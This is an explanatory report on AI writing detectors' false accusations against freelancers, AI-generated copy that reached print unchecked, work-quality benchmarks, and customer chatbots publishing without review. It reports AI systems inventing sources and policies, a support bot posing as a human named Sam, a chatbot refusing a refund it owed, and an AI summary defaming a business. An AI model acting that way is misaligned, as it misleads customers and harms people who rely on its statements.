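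Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (*Know Thyself?*, 2025) asked ten models whether they had written each of 1,000 texts of about 500 words. Each model had written 100 of them, so always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. The models were right 72% of the time on average. GPT-5 almost never said it had written a text, while GLM-4.5 said so for nearly half. When the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they did no better than chance, and about 98% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model.

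Other studies have found that some models recognise their own text clearly more often than chance, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). None of this measures how often a chatbot mistakes human writing for a machine's, because every text in Bai's test came from a model. A little evidence on that comes from *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), which compared several detectors. One method, built on the small general-purpose model GPT-5 Nano, flagged 47% of 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The lawyer Antony Haynes gave ChatGPT seven excerpts of his own pre-pandemic writing, and it put the chance of AI authorship at 30% or more for every one (ABA Journal, *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*).

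A chatbot asked for the source of a suspect passage can invent a reference, as it can when asked for any other source. If it has web access, it may find a real page, which the client can open and compare with the passage.

Public accounts of a client dropping a writer over a source that a chatbot invented are hard to find, perhaps because such disputes stay in private emails. The nearest well-documented case involved a false accusation of sexual harassment. In 2023 a lawyer asked ChatGPT to list legal scholars who had sexually harassed someone. It named Jonathan Turley of George Washington University and cited a 2018 *Washington Post* article about a class trip to Alaska, as Sankaran (2023) reports in *ChatGPT cooks up fake sexual harassment scandal and names real law professor*. The article did not exist, and Turley had never taken the trip or taught at the school named. Turley could point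 to those facts, but a freelancer accused of copying a nonexistent article would have to show that nobody ever published it, which is much harder.

### Writers who lost work over a score

Kimberly Gasuras, a local news reporter in Ohio for 24 years, also wrote blog posts for companies through the platform WritersAccess. The platform told her that the detector Originality.ai had flagged her work. She replied that she did not use AI, got no answer, and began running her articles through other detectors before submitting them. A few months later, WritersAccess suspended her account, citing excessive use of AI (Germain, *AI Detectors Get It Wrong. Writers Are Being Fired Anyway*, Gizmodo, 2024).

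Germain also interviewed a copywriter he calls Mark, who had worked with the same client for three years when he learned by email that his latest article had been rated 95% likely to be AI-generated. Mark sent the client his Google Doc draft, with timestamps showing that he had written it himself. The relationship ended anyway. He said it cost him 90% of his income, and he took a maintenance job at a local store.

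These are the writers' own accounts, and nobody has counted how many freelancers have lost work this way. Part of the demand for detectors comes from companies that expect Google to rank AI-written pages lower. Google told Germain that it acts against mass-produced, low-value content, however people make it, and does not penalise a site simply for using AI.

Detectors can also hurt a writer's chances of getting new work. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (NPR, October 2026) describes how a prospective client emailed the ghostwriter Sally McGraw to say that several detectors had flagged her sample. The client hired someone else, but told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit. McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping her writing will look more human.

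The public evidence does not show whether some of the most public accusations of AI use are true or false. Jerry Falade's agents withdrew his first crime novel, which had drawn a two-book offer reported at over $2 million, after people who had read the manuscript said it looked like AI. The agents could no longer establish how he had written it. Falade denies using AI and says that nobody asked him, according to Illingworth (2026) in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*. In November 2026 the detector Pangram attributed over 70% of a *New York Times* opinion essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert to AI. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* that Alpert denies it too.

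### What a detector measures

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The usual measure is perplexity, which comes from the probability that the model gives the whole text:

perplexity = P(t₁ … tₘ)^(−1/m)

Here m is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if the probability is one in fifty, the perplexity is 50. Models tend to choose likely tokens, so their writing usually scores low. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tests such tools, GPTZero also uses burstiness, which is how much the surprise varies across the text.

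Pangram and Originality.ai each train a classifier on many examples of human and machine writing. Pangram repeatedly retrains its classifier on human texts that are hard to classify, to reduce false positives.

Both methods judge style, so they can mistake a person's predictable writing for a machine's. A tool based on perplexity may also flag an old published text as machine-written because the model saw it in training. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a plagiarism checker can show the matching source, but nobody can check a detector's verdict against outside evidence.

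Clients also misread the scores. When Germain tested one of his own articles, Originality.ai's score of "30% AI" meant 70% confidence that a human had written it. Pangram's percentage instead estimates how much of the text a machine wrote. A client who confuses the two may accuse a writer of generating 30% of an article that the tool classified as human-written.

### How often detectors flag human writing

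The best tests of AI detectors use writing from before ChatGPT, because a flag on it is almost certainly wrong. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 such passages. Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 well-known authors. The table gives the share of human texts that each tool wrongly flagged. RoBERTa is an older, free detector trained on output from GPT-2.

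| Test | Human text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Blog posts | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 65% |
| Jabarian and Imas | News | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 78% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Amazon reviews | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 31% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Résumés | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 69% |
| Epoch AI | Blog posts | 0% | 0% | 1% | not tested |
| Epoch AI | Fiction | 0% | 0% | 10% | not tested |
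| Epoch AI | Scientific writing | 0% | 0% | 1% | not tested |

OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy. The newer commercial tools are clearly much better than the detectors behind the early scandals. But Jabarian and Imas set each tool's threshold, the score above which it flags a text, to suit their own collection of texts, which makes the tools look more accurate than they are. Finding no errors in 495 passages is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%.

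The risk of a false accusation depends heavily on the detector used. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026) tested five detectors on ten of the Guild's own articles from 2022 or earlier. Pangram gave every article an AI score of 0%, and Originality.ai gave none more than 1%. ZeroGPT gave an obituary of Joan Didion 66%, and Sidekicker.ai gave all ten articles at least 71%.

A good detector can still misjudge a short extract. In August 2026 someone accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI for a passage of about 300 words, which Pangram had marked as 100% AI with high confidence. DeBoer reports in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* that Pangram marked the whole 5,000-word essay as 100% human, also with high confidence.

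### Second-language writers and polished drafts

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven AI detectors wrongly flagged as machine-written, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers, but almost none by American eighth-graders. The flagged essays had low perplexity, meaning a language model could easily predict their wording, probably because their writers used a smaller vocabulary. Asking ChatGPT to make the word choices sound more native reduced the false flags (*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025)).

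Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 free detectors on manuscripts by non-native writers that a professional editing service had handled. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rate ranged from 0% for one detector to 100% for another. Human editing raised the rate from 25% to 32% for one tool and lowered it from 17% to 8% for another. The study did not include commercial tools or a comparison group of native writers. Turnitin, which sells detection to universities, says its detector shows a gap in false positives between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. An independent test of current commercial tools that compared writers by first language would be more useful to an agency with writers abroad.

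AI detectors can perform worse in languages other than English. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) found that Originality.ai wrongly flagged 8% of human-written Arabic articles as AI-generated.

Writers who use AI only to improve their prose run a much larger risk of being flagged. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a Google model rewrote the abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The model was told to do more than correct grammar, so the flags correctly indicated that a machine was involved, but they would be a poor reason to drop a freelancer whose contract allows such help.

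### What a flag is worth

Even a low false positive rate can produce many false accusations when most writers are honest. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are machine-written. Its detector flags 90% of the machine-written drafts and 4% of the human ones, the overall false positive rate that Epoch AI found for Originality.ai. It therefore flags 90 machine-written drafts and 36 of the 900 human ones, so 36 of the 126 flagged drafts are human work.

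| Machine-written drafts in 1,000 | False positive rate | Machine-written drafts flagged | Human drafts flagged | Human share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 90 | 36 | 29% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 50 | 4% | 45 | 38 | 46% |

The last row shows an agency whose writers use AI half as often, where the same tool is wrong about nearly half of the people it flags. In the second row, a flagged writer is 91% likely to have used AI, though a client who hears "1% false positives" may conclude that the figure is 99%.

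Jonathan Gillham, the chief executive of Originality.ai, told Germain that detectors suit professional writers better than students, because a larger volume of work gives the algorithm more chances to get it right. This is true if the client looks at the whole record, but if the client acts on the first flag, submitting more work raises the writer's risk of a false accusation. At a 1% false-positive rate, somebody who submits 100 articles a year has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, assuming that the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because people keep their style from one article to the next. A few writers may therefore be flagged repeatedly, and for these writers a second flag is only weak evidence that the first was right.

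### Screening, then asking

Detectors still have a reasonable use as a first screen. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice that by February 2023, when it had to close temporarily to new work. An editor in that position could use a detector to decide what to read closely. With the 1% rate above, the editor would need to look closely at 99 of 1,000 drafts, including 90 of the 100 machine-written ones.

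Jabarian and Imas suggest choosing the highest acceptable false positive rate and then setting the detector's threshold to meet it. With a limit of 0.5%, only Pangram still detected AI text reliably in their test. A client should also count only a full "AI" verdict, because GPTZero's false positive rate on admissions essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when researchers included "mixed" and less confident verdicts (*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026)).

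Requiring two detectors to agree would further reduce the number of texts flagged as AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero classified as human 108 of 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI. Whether a human or AI wrote those articles is unknown, so the disagreement doesn't show which tool was wrong.

Detectors catch careless users more often than those determined to hide their use of AI. After Karr and colleagues put AI rewrites through Undetectable AI, a "humaniser" that disguises machine text, the detectors caught fewer than 4%. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust against a different humaniser, so results depend on the product. But an agency that punishes on scores alone may penalise a freelancer who openly polished her own draft with AI and miss one who paid for a humaniser.

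Neil Clarke, the editor of *Clarkesworld*, does not screen with detectors but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He told NPR that submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". That works for a magazine, which has no obligation to strangers who submit work. It is less fair to someone like Mark, who had an established client and lost his income. Rejecting work without explanation also gives the writer no chance to reply.

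A fair inquiry would begin by telling the writer which tool flagged which text and asking how they wrote it. The client should test the whole piece, then run the writer's work from before ChatGPT through the same tool. A high score on the older work would suggest that the tool is reacting to the writer's style. Mark's client had worked with him since before ChatGPT and so probably had suitable articles on file.

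Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision history, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation. According to the ABA Journal, a law student accused of using AI on an appellate brief had eight weeks of documents and instructor feedback, and her school dismissed the case. Revision history is not conclusive, because a person can retype a chatbot's answer. Interview recordings, notes and marked-up sources are harder to fake. The client also needs to check what the contract allowed. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, argues that a publisher commits a material breach if it cancels a contract based only on a detector's result.

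A client who accuses a writer of plagiarism should produce the older text. The client can then compare wording, structure and shared mistakes, and the writer can respond to each. If the only evidence that this text exists is a title supplied by a chatbot, the client should withdraw the accusation.

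## Copy that is unfit to publish

Unfit copy is text that someone ordered, received and passed on even though it was wrong for its purpose. Four faults are common in public cases: leftover chatbot text, invented content, false claims about a product or brand, and old material presented as new.

### Leftover chatbot text

A chatbot often puts its draft and its remarks about the draft in a single reply. Anyone who copies the whole reply copies the remarks too, and they get published unless someone rereads the text.

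In July 2026 Marie Claire Australia published an article on the new film of *The Odyssey* in which one paragraph was a chatbot's comment on its own wording. The chatbot called the latest version "more magazine-style" and compared two ways of saying that Robert Pattinson plays a villain. The publisher, Are Media, replied that the reporter had used AI to refine the wording, which its policy allows. This doesn't explain how the paragraph got past the editors, who Are Media said handle everything the magazine publishes. The magazine took the article down.

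Tobitt reports a similar slip in the *Telegraph* in May, when a paragraph halfway through a story about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping offered "two additional subheads" that would keep up an "authoritative, broadsheet pace". The newspaper soon deleted it and declined to comment. Bristol Live's Facebook post, which ended with an offer of alternative headlines, also included the chatbot's remark that the user "didn't include specific instructions", so it had rewritten the text in a "punchy, scannable format". In Pakistan, the newspaper *Dawn* printed an offer to write a snappier "front-page style" version of a business story, and its editor apologised (KGTV's *Fact or Fiction*).

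Such remarks are strong evidence that nobody read the final version properly, though they do readers little harm and the rest of the article may be sound.

### The summer reading list

In February 2025 Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, put together a summer guide called "Heat Index" for King Features, a Hearst-owned syndicate that sells comics, columns and ready-made supplements to newspapers. He asked ChatGPT for book recommendations and did not check them. In *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (Beres and Warzel, 2025), he says that he submitted his first draft and that King Features apparently accepted it without substantive changes.

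*The Philadelphia Inquirer* printed the guide on 15 May and the *Chicago Sun-Times* on 18 May. More than half of the 15 books it recommended did not exist, though some, such as Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine*, were real (Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*). The false entries paired well-known novelists with titles that suited them. Andy Weir, who writes science fiction, was credited with *The Last Algorithm*, and Isabel Allende with a climate novel called *Tidewater*. ChatGPT presumably made up these titles the same way it invents references.

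The guide had other errors. An article about hammocks quoted Mark Ellison as an official of Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Ellison is a real person who once wrote about hammocks for North Carolina's tourism board, but he runs his own company and has never worked for the park service. Another article quoted a Cornell food anthropologist who does not appear to exist.

King Features had a strict policy against using AI to create content and said that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of it. Victor Lim of Chicago Public Media, which owns the *Sun-Times*, told 404 Media that nobody there had reviewed the guide because they "falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process" at the syndicate (404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). The *Inquirer* put its name on the cover, but its newsroom had no part in editing the guide (The Philadelphia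 Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025)). Anyone in this chain could have exposed the list in the three months between writing and printing by searching for one of the false titles.

Buscaglia accepted the blame. He said he did such work late at night after a day job, in a market where he had seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words. King Features stopped working with him. The *Sun-Times* did not charge subscribers for the edition and now requires licensed material to meet the newspaper's editorial standards.

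A similar article in the Dutch edition of *Harper's Bazaar* described five real Dutch books of 2024 but got the plots wrong. Searching for the titles would not have caught these errors. Thomas Heerma van Voss, who wrote one of the books, noticed them. He asked ChatGPT what his book was about and got a description similar to the article's. The magazine's publisher later admitted that AI had written the article.

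### Coca-Cola's Ballard quotation

Coca-Cola's "Classic" campaign of April 2025 showed someone typing passages from famous books that mention the drink, with the red Coca-Cola logo in place of the name. One advertisement used a sentence from "Extreme Metaphors by J.G. Ballard" and dated it to 1967.

*Extreme Metaphors* is a collection of interviews with Ballard from 1967 to 2008, not a book he wrote. Dan O'Hara and Simon Sellars edited and published it in 2012, three years after his death. The sentence comes from a 1985 interview in French, according to DesignRush, and the English words are O'Hara's translation. O'Hara noticed that the typist in the advertisement misspelled Shanghai, the city where Ballard was born, although the book spells it correctly (Fortune, 2025). The 1967 date probably came from the book's subtitle.

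VML, the agency behind the campaign, said it had used AI only in the early research, to find books that mention the brand, and that people had then checked the facts and asked for permission. If so, it is unclear whether the software or a person mislabeled a book of interviews as a work by Ballard. Either way, the human check missed the error. The book does mention Coca-Cola, as the research required, but the advertisement needed a sentence that Ballard himself had typed.

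The trade press did not notice the error at first. Creative Bloq's *Coca-Cola's new 'literary' ad is an instant classic* praised the campaign in April, and one of the book's editors pointed out the mistake in May.

### Google's old cheese description

Google planned to promote its Gemini model during the 2025 Super Bowl with advertisements about small businesses. In one, Gemini appeared to write a product description for the Wisconsin Cheese Mart that said gouda accounts for "50 to 60 percent" of the world's cheese consumption. The blogger Nate Hake pointed out that this was false. A Google executive, Jerry Dischler, replied that the figure was not a hallucination because several websites carried it (BBC's *Google remakes Super Bowl ad after AI cheese gaffe*). Gemini may have taken the figure from such websites, but that does not make it correct.

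Archived copies show that the shop's website had carried the same description since at least 2020, years before Gemini existed (Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Super Bowl Ad Fiasco Somehow Gets Worse*). Either Gemini never wrote the text or it reproduced what the shop already had, as Futurism noted. The case is therefore better evidence of stale copy than of hallucination, though people often treat it as an example of the latter. The advertisement presented a description at least four years old as new and repeated a false figure that nobody had checked.

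McNulty, the cheese seller in the advertisement, told WPR that the figure had come from another website. He asked Google to change it, and Google removed the claim. He still recommended AI tools, arguing that anything taken from the internet needs the same fact-checking.

If a business gives a writing tool its own website as source material, the model may reuse a discontinued offer or an old statistic because nothing on the page marks it as out of date. One of Nota's news sites made a similar mistake when it reported a two-year-old Utah bill as new.

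### What the brief leaves out

A common cause of these faults is a brief that omits what the client takes for granted. Suppose a garden centre in Leeds asks a chatbot for 200 words about tomato plants for its website. The owner knows that the customers are British, it is already May, the shop sells young plants rather than seeds, and the law restricts what an advertisement may promise. None of this is in the request, so the model fills the gaps with whatever is typical of web pages about tomatoes. The copy may use American spelling, give temperatures in Fahrenheit and include advice on sowing seeds in March.

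Typical answers can cause trouble even when the client specifies what they want. In 2024, ChatGPT used American spelling by default, and a request for Australian English produced text full of "mate" and "you ripper" (Mumbrella's *Four telltale signs ChatGPT wrote your opinion piece*). The editors of The Grind, a Toronto magazine, listed American spelling among the signs that made them strongly suspect AI had written seven articles they had commissioned, and they delayed the issue.

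The prompts in the published cases left out more basic instructions. Someone who asks for summer books doesn't think to specify that the books must be real. The Bristol Live user apparently pasted in a story without instructions, and the chatbot inferred the task from earlier ones.

In an experiment with *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and what format the client expected. Human experts rated GPT-5's work lower than its work from the full prompts, and the model struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment did not separately test the effect of omitting the audience or the date.

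More than half of the PDF files GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. The squares disappeared after researchers added instructions that a client would never think to write, telling the model to avoid unusual characters and to look at each page as an image before submitting. The new prompt also raised GPT-5's win rate against human experts by five percentage points, but serious formatting errors in its PowerPoint files fell only from 86% to 64%.

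A fuller brief can't solve the whole problem. Claude, Gemini and Grok had the complete prompts, and experts still rejected their work most often for not following the instructions.

### GDPval

GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The main results cover 220 tasks, each of which would have taken an expert about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation compared a model's deliverable with a human professional's without being told which was which.

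In autumn 2025 the experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as or better than the human ones. The result is more credible because OpenAI ran the test and a rival's model won. The graders may sometimes have recognised a model from its output, since OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok's output occasionally included its name. Among OpenAI's models, the win rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39% for GPT-5. These models are a year old, and newer ones probably score higher.

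Experts also graded the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to human work. They considered about 29% of these unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, for instance by insulting a customer. In 23% of the ratings, the second expert preferred the model's version. Most of the rest was usable but weaker than the human work. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of comparisons, so these ratings suggest that up to about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use.

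Checking the work takes up most of the time a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time for a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the job from scratch if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

For GPT-5, the model's working time M is about 4.5 minutes, the time R to review its deliverable is 109 minutes, the share w of tasks on which it beats the human is 0.39, and the time H the professional would need alone is 404 minutes. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 11% less than working alone. Without review or corrections, the model would be about 90 times as fast as the professional, which may be why some buyers are tempted to skip the review.

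The estimate assumes that a professional would start again instead of correcting a flawed draft, which makes the model look less useful than it is. It also leaves out the damage from serious errors that the reviewer misses, which has the opposite effect.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter standard and covered a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected 240 completed freelance projects with their briefs, files and deliverables. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the professional's.

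The six agents in the first test almost always failed. The evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of their deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. A deliverable could have several faults. In one kind of failure, a video ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

Newer models have done much better, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

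| Agent | Projects done at least as well as by the professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| Manus (best in the first test) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The best score rose more than sixfold in less than a year, partly because the newest agents had larger budgets and worked with a second agent that criticised each draft. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project (Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*), while the newest could spend up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Fable 5 led the table in July 2026, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

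A deliverable can look good and still be unfit to use. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the actual 3D model it supplied was malformed. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, nearly three times the share that human evaluators accepted.

### How writing compares with other work

The Remote Labor Index's low scores are weak evidence about writing, because many of its projects involve 3D design, video or architecture. Mazeika and colleagues found that the agents did well on report writing and on making advertisements and logos, and that they matched or beat the professional on several of the image tasks. But the six agents had only about 25 successes in total, so these findings are based on a few projects.

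GDPval found less encouraging results for plain text. GPT-5 did best, but all the models had low win rates. Claude did better than the other models on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. The text tasks come from different occupations than the others, so the lower win rates on text may reflect harder jobs rather than weaker writing. Models did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, which would include many product descriptions and short articles.

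Both tests probably overstate how well a model would do with an ordinary client's brief. Brand and Burnham (2026) observe in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. For the Remote Labor Index, freelancers supplied the briefs and files from their projects, and the researchers asked them for anything missing. A client who sends a chatbot a two-line brief leaves out much more.

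Some editors have liked copy until they learned that a machine wrote it. Nicholas Hune-Brown of The Local, a Toronto magazine, investigated a freelancer whose supposed interviewees denied speaking to her. He called one of her pieces "a good ChatGPT piece" and could see why people would enjoy it, but it had no value to him unless a person had created it.

In January 2023, the American technology news site CNET corrected 41 of the 77 financial explainers it had made with an in-house AI tool. Its editors had audited the full set after readers found mistakes in one AI-assisted article. Only a few of the corrected articles needed substantial changes, while others had faults such as transposed digits or incomplete company names. The tool is long out of date, but the errors also got past editors, who had outlined, expanded and edited every article before publication.

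## Writing tools that publish without human review

CNET's editors missed errors in articles they had read, but some tools publish text that no employee reads first. These include website chatbots and software that sends support emails or posts news summaries by itself. Staff can test such a tool before launch and read samples afterwards, but they can't catch a particular false sentence before it reaches someone who may act on it.

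### From question to reply

Suppose a customer of an online furniture shop types, "My sofa came six weeks ago and it doesn't fit through the door. Can I return it?" The software searches the shop's help pages and policies and picks the few passages closest to the question. It gives these to the model along with the shop's standing instructions (be friendly, answer from the passages, send complaints to staff) and the conversation so far. The model writes a reply, the software may screen it for banned topics, and the customer reads it a few seconds later.

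Suppose a shop cut its return period from 60 days to 30 but left the old page online. If the search fetches the old page, the model will probably offer a refund to a customer who is past the 30-day limit. The reply matches its source, so even checking it against the fetched passages would not catch the error.

The shop may also have no page that covers the question. Perhaps the sofa was made to order and the shop doesn't take those back, but that rule appears only in a PDF that nobody gave to the tool. The search returns the ordinary returns page and the model applies it to the sofa. It should reply that a member of staff needs to look at the order, but models tend to guess when they lack an answer. The shop's instructions may also encourage guessing, since shops buy chatbots to answer questions.

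A model's reply to a customer can be wrong even when the documents it draws on are correct and complete. Suppose a shop's returns page says that customers pay for collection, and an upset customer wants to return a sofa. The model may promise free collection because its instructions ask for warmth and support messages in its training text often offer upset customers something.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

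Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the lower rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after the trip.

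Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for return flights between Vancouver and Toronto, and applied for the lower fare on 17 November. After months of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. A representative conceded the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt then took the dispute to British Columbia's small claims tribunal.

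In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but Rivers answered that customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of the C$650.88 difference between the fares plus interest and fees. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision.

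There is little evidence that the chatbot hallucinated, though people often cite the case as an example. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the chat took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may have sent a prewritten reply. If so, a person wrote the false sentence and nobody compared it with the policy page. Rivers's reasoning would apply either way, because it concerned the airline's responsibility for its website and not the type of software.

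### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners look up city rules. The news site The Markup and the local newsroom THE CITY tested it the following spring. Asked whether a shop could go cashless, the chatbot answered, "Yes, you can make your store cashless in New York City", according to Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*. The city had banned cashless shops in 2020. Other replies stated that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

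Most of the published errors told a business that it could do something illegal. The reporters were asking about things the law forbids, so any wrong answer would say they were allowed. The errors could therefore have come from missing documents as easily as from over-helpfulness.

Air Canada could settle its chatbot's false promise by paying the difference in fares. New York City could not fix its chatbot's bad advice with a payment, because a shopkeeper who followed it would still have been breaking the law. The reporting documents the answers that testers and curious readers received, and The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) does not name a business that acted on one.

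The city kept the tool online after the first reports (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*). Adams promised that it would improve. Officials corrected some answers, appeared to limit the questions it would take, and added a warning not to use its responses as "legal or professional advice". That warning left the tool with little purpose, since the city had built it to tell business owners the rules.

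The city took nearly two years to shut down the chatbot, and did so under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. In January 2026 Mamdani, looking for savings to reduce a $12 billion budget gap, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a note that its "beta test has ended". Mamdani's staff had picked it from news coverage as a place to save money, so the closure was not a general retreat from AI. By July the new administration had begun to embrace AI, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

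### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant from the start-up Anysphere, noticed that the software logged them out when they switched devices. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam", a bot, which said this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The policy did not exist, but the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek.

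Many programmers work on more than one machine, so a one-device limit was a good reason to leave. After the user posted about the email on Hacker News and Reddit, others said they had cancelled their subscriptions (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). Michael Truell, a cofounder, apologised on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts. Cursor refunded the user and began labelling AI replies in its support email, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

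The most likely cause is that no help page explained the bug, because the company had not yet found it. The customer had asked for a reason, and when software limits the number of devices, the reason is usually a rule. A human agent with the same help pages might also have guessed wrong, but would probably have asked a colleague after several customers reported the same problem.

Giving the software a human name, Sam, made the error worse, because customers had no reason to doubt a policy that an employee seemed to have confirmed in writing. Some were angry afterwards that nobody had told them Sam wasn't a person.

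Two more recent complaints concern bots that gave customers no way forward. In April 2026 the open-source project Albumentations received an email from OpenAI offering six months of ChatGPT Pro, but the button led to a "Promo Unavailable" message. Albumentations' *OpenAI support is an AI* (2026) describes trying every channel to reach a person and getting emails signed "Mayumi, OpenAI Support", which the writer believes came from a machine. That Privacy Guy's *Bolt's ChatBot Runs Amok* describes a support chatbot at the delivery company Bolt that acknowledged a missing food item, twice refused a refund, and changed persona in between, as if a person had reviewed the case. Both accounts give only the customer's side. If the Bolt account is accurate, the chatbot refused the refund despite getting the facts right, so a company checking only for false statements would have missed the problem.

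### Automated news text

News publishers used software to write routine reports long before they used language models. In August 2023 the American newspaper chain Gannett paused an AI service that turned high-school sports scores into match reports. *The Columbus Dispatch* had published one report with unfilled placeholders in place of the teams' mascot names. The error embarrassed the newspaper but probably misled nobody, because any reader could see that something was missing.

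Apple's news summaries caused a more serious problem because their errors appeared to come from news publishers. iPhones condensed several notifications from a news app into one line and showed it under the publisher's name. In December 2024, one such line falsely reported under the BBC's name that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had not written the line or chosen the tool, and it could not correct the text on readers' phones. It complained, and Apple suspended summaries for news apps in January 2025.

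### Google's AI Overviews in court

An automated text can harm a business that is neither its publisher nor a customer. In January 2026, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam" when anyone typed in the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. The AI Overview above the search results, a summary that a language model writes from web pages, began with "Yes". It described the shop as known for dubious business practices, listed the features of the supposed scam, and advised readers what to do. The publisher sells books and magazines on subjects such as technology and history.

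The Munich Regional Court's judgment, LG München I (2026), traces the overview's answer to its sources. The first source listed was a law firm's article warning about a different company, and it did not mention the publisher. The overview applied the article's accusations to the publisher. One version accused the publisher of billing people for "company listings" and "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that had never taken place. None of the linked pages connected the two businesses. The question was worded as if there were a scam, and the model combined that assumption with the warning the search had found.

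Other accusations, such as that the publisher ignored phone calls and letters, may have come from customer reviews. Google showed the court several negative reviews. The judges replied that anonymous reviews did not prove the claims and that Google had not shown that it checked them.

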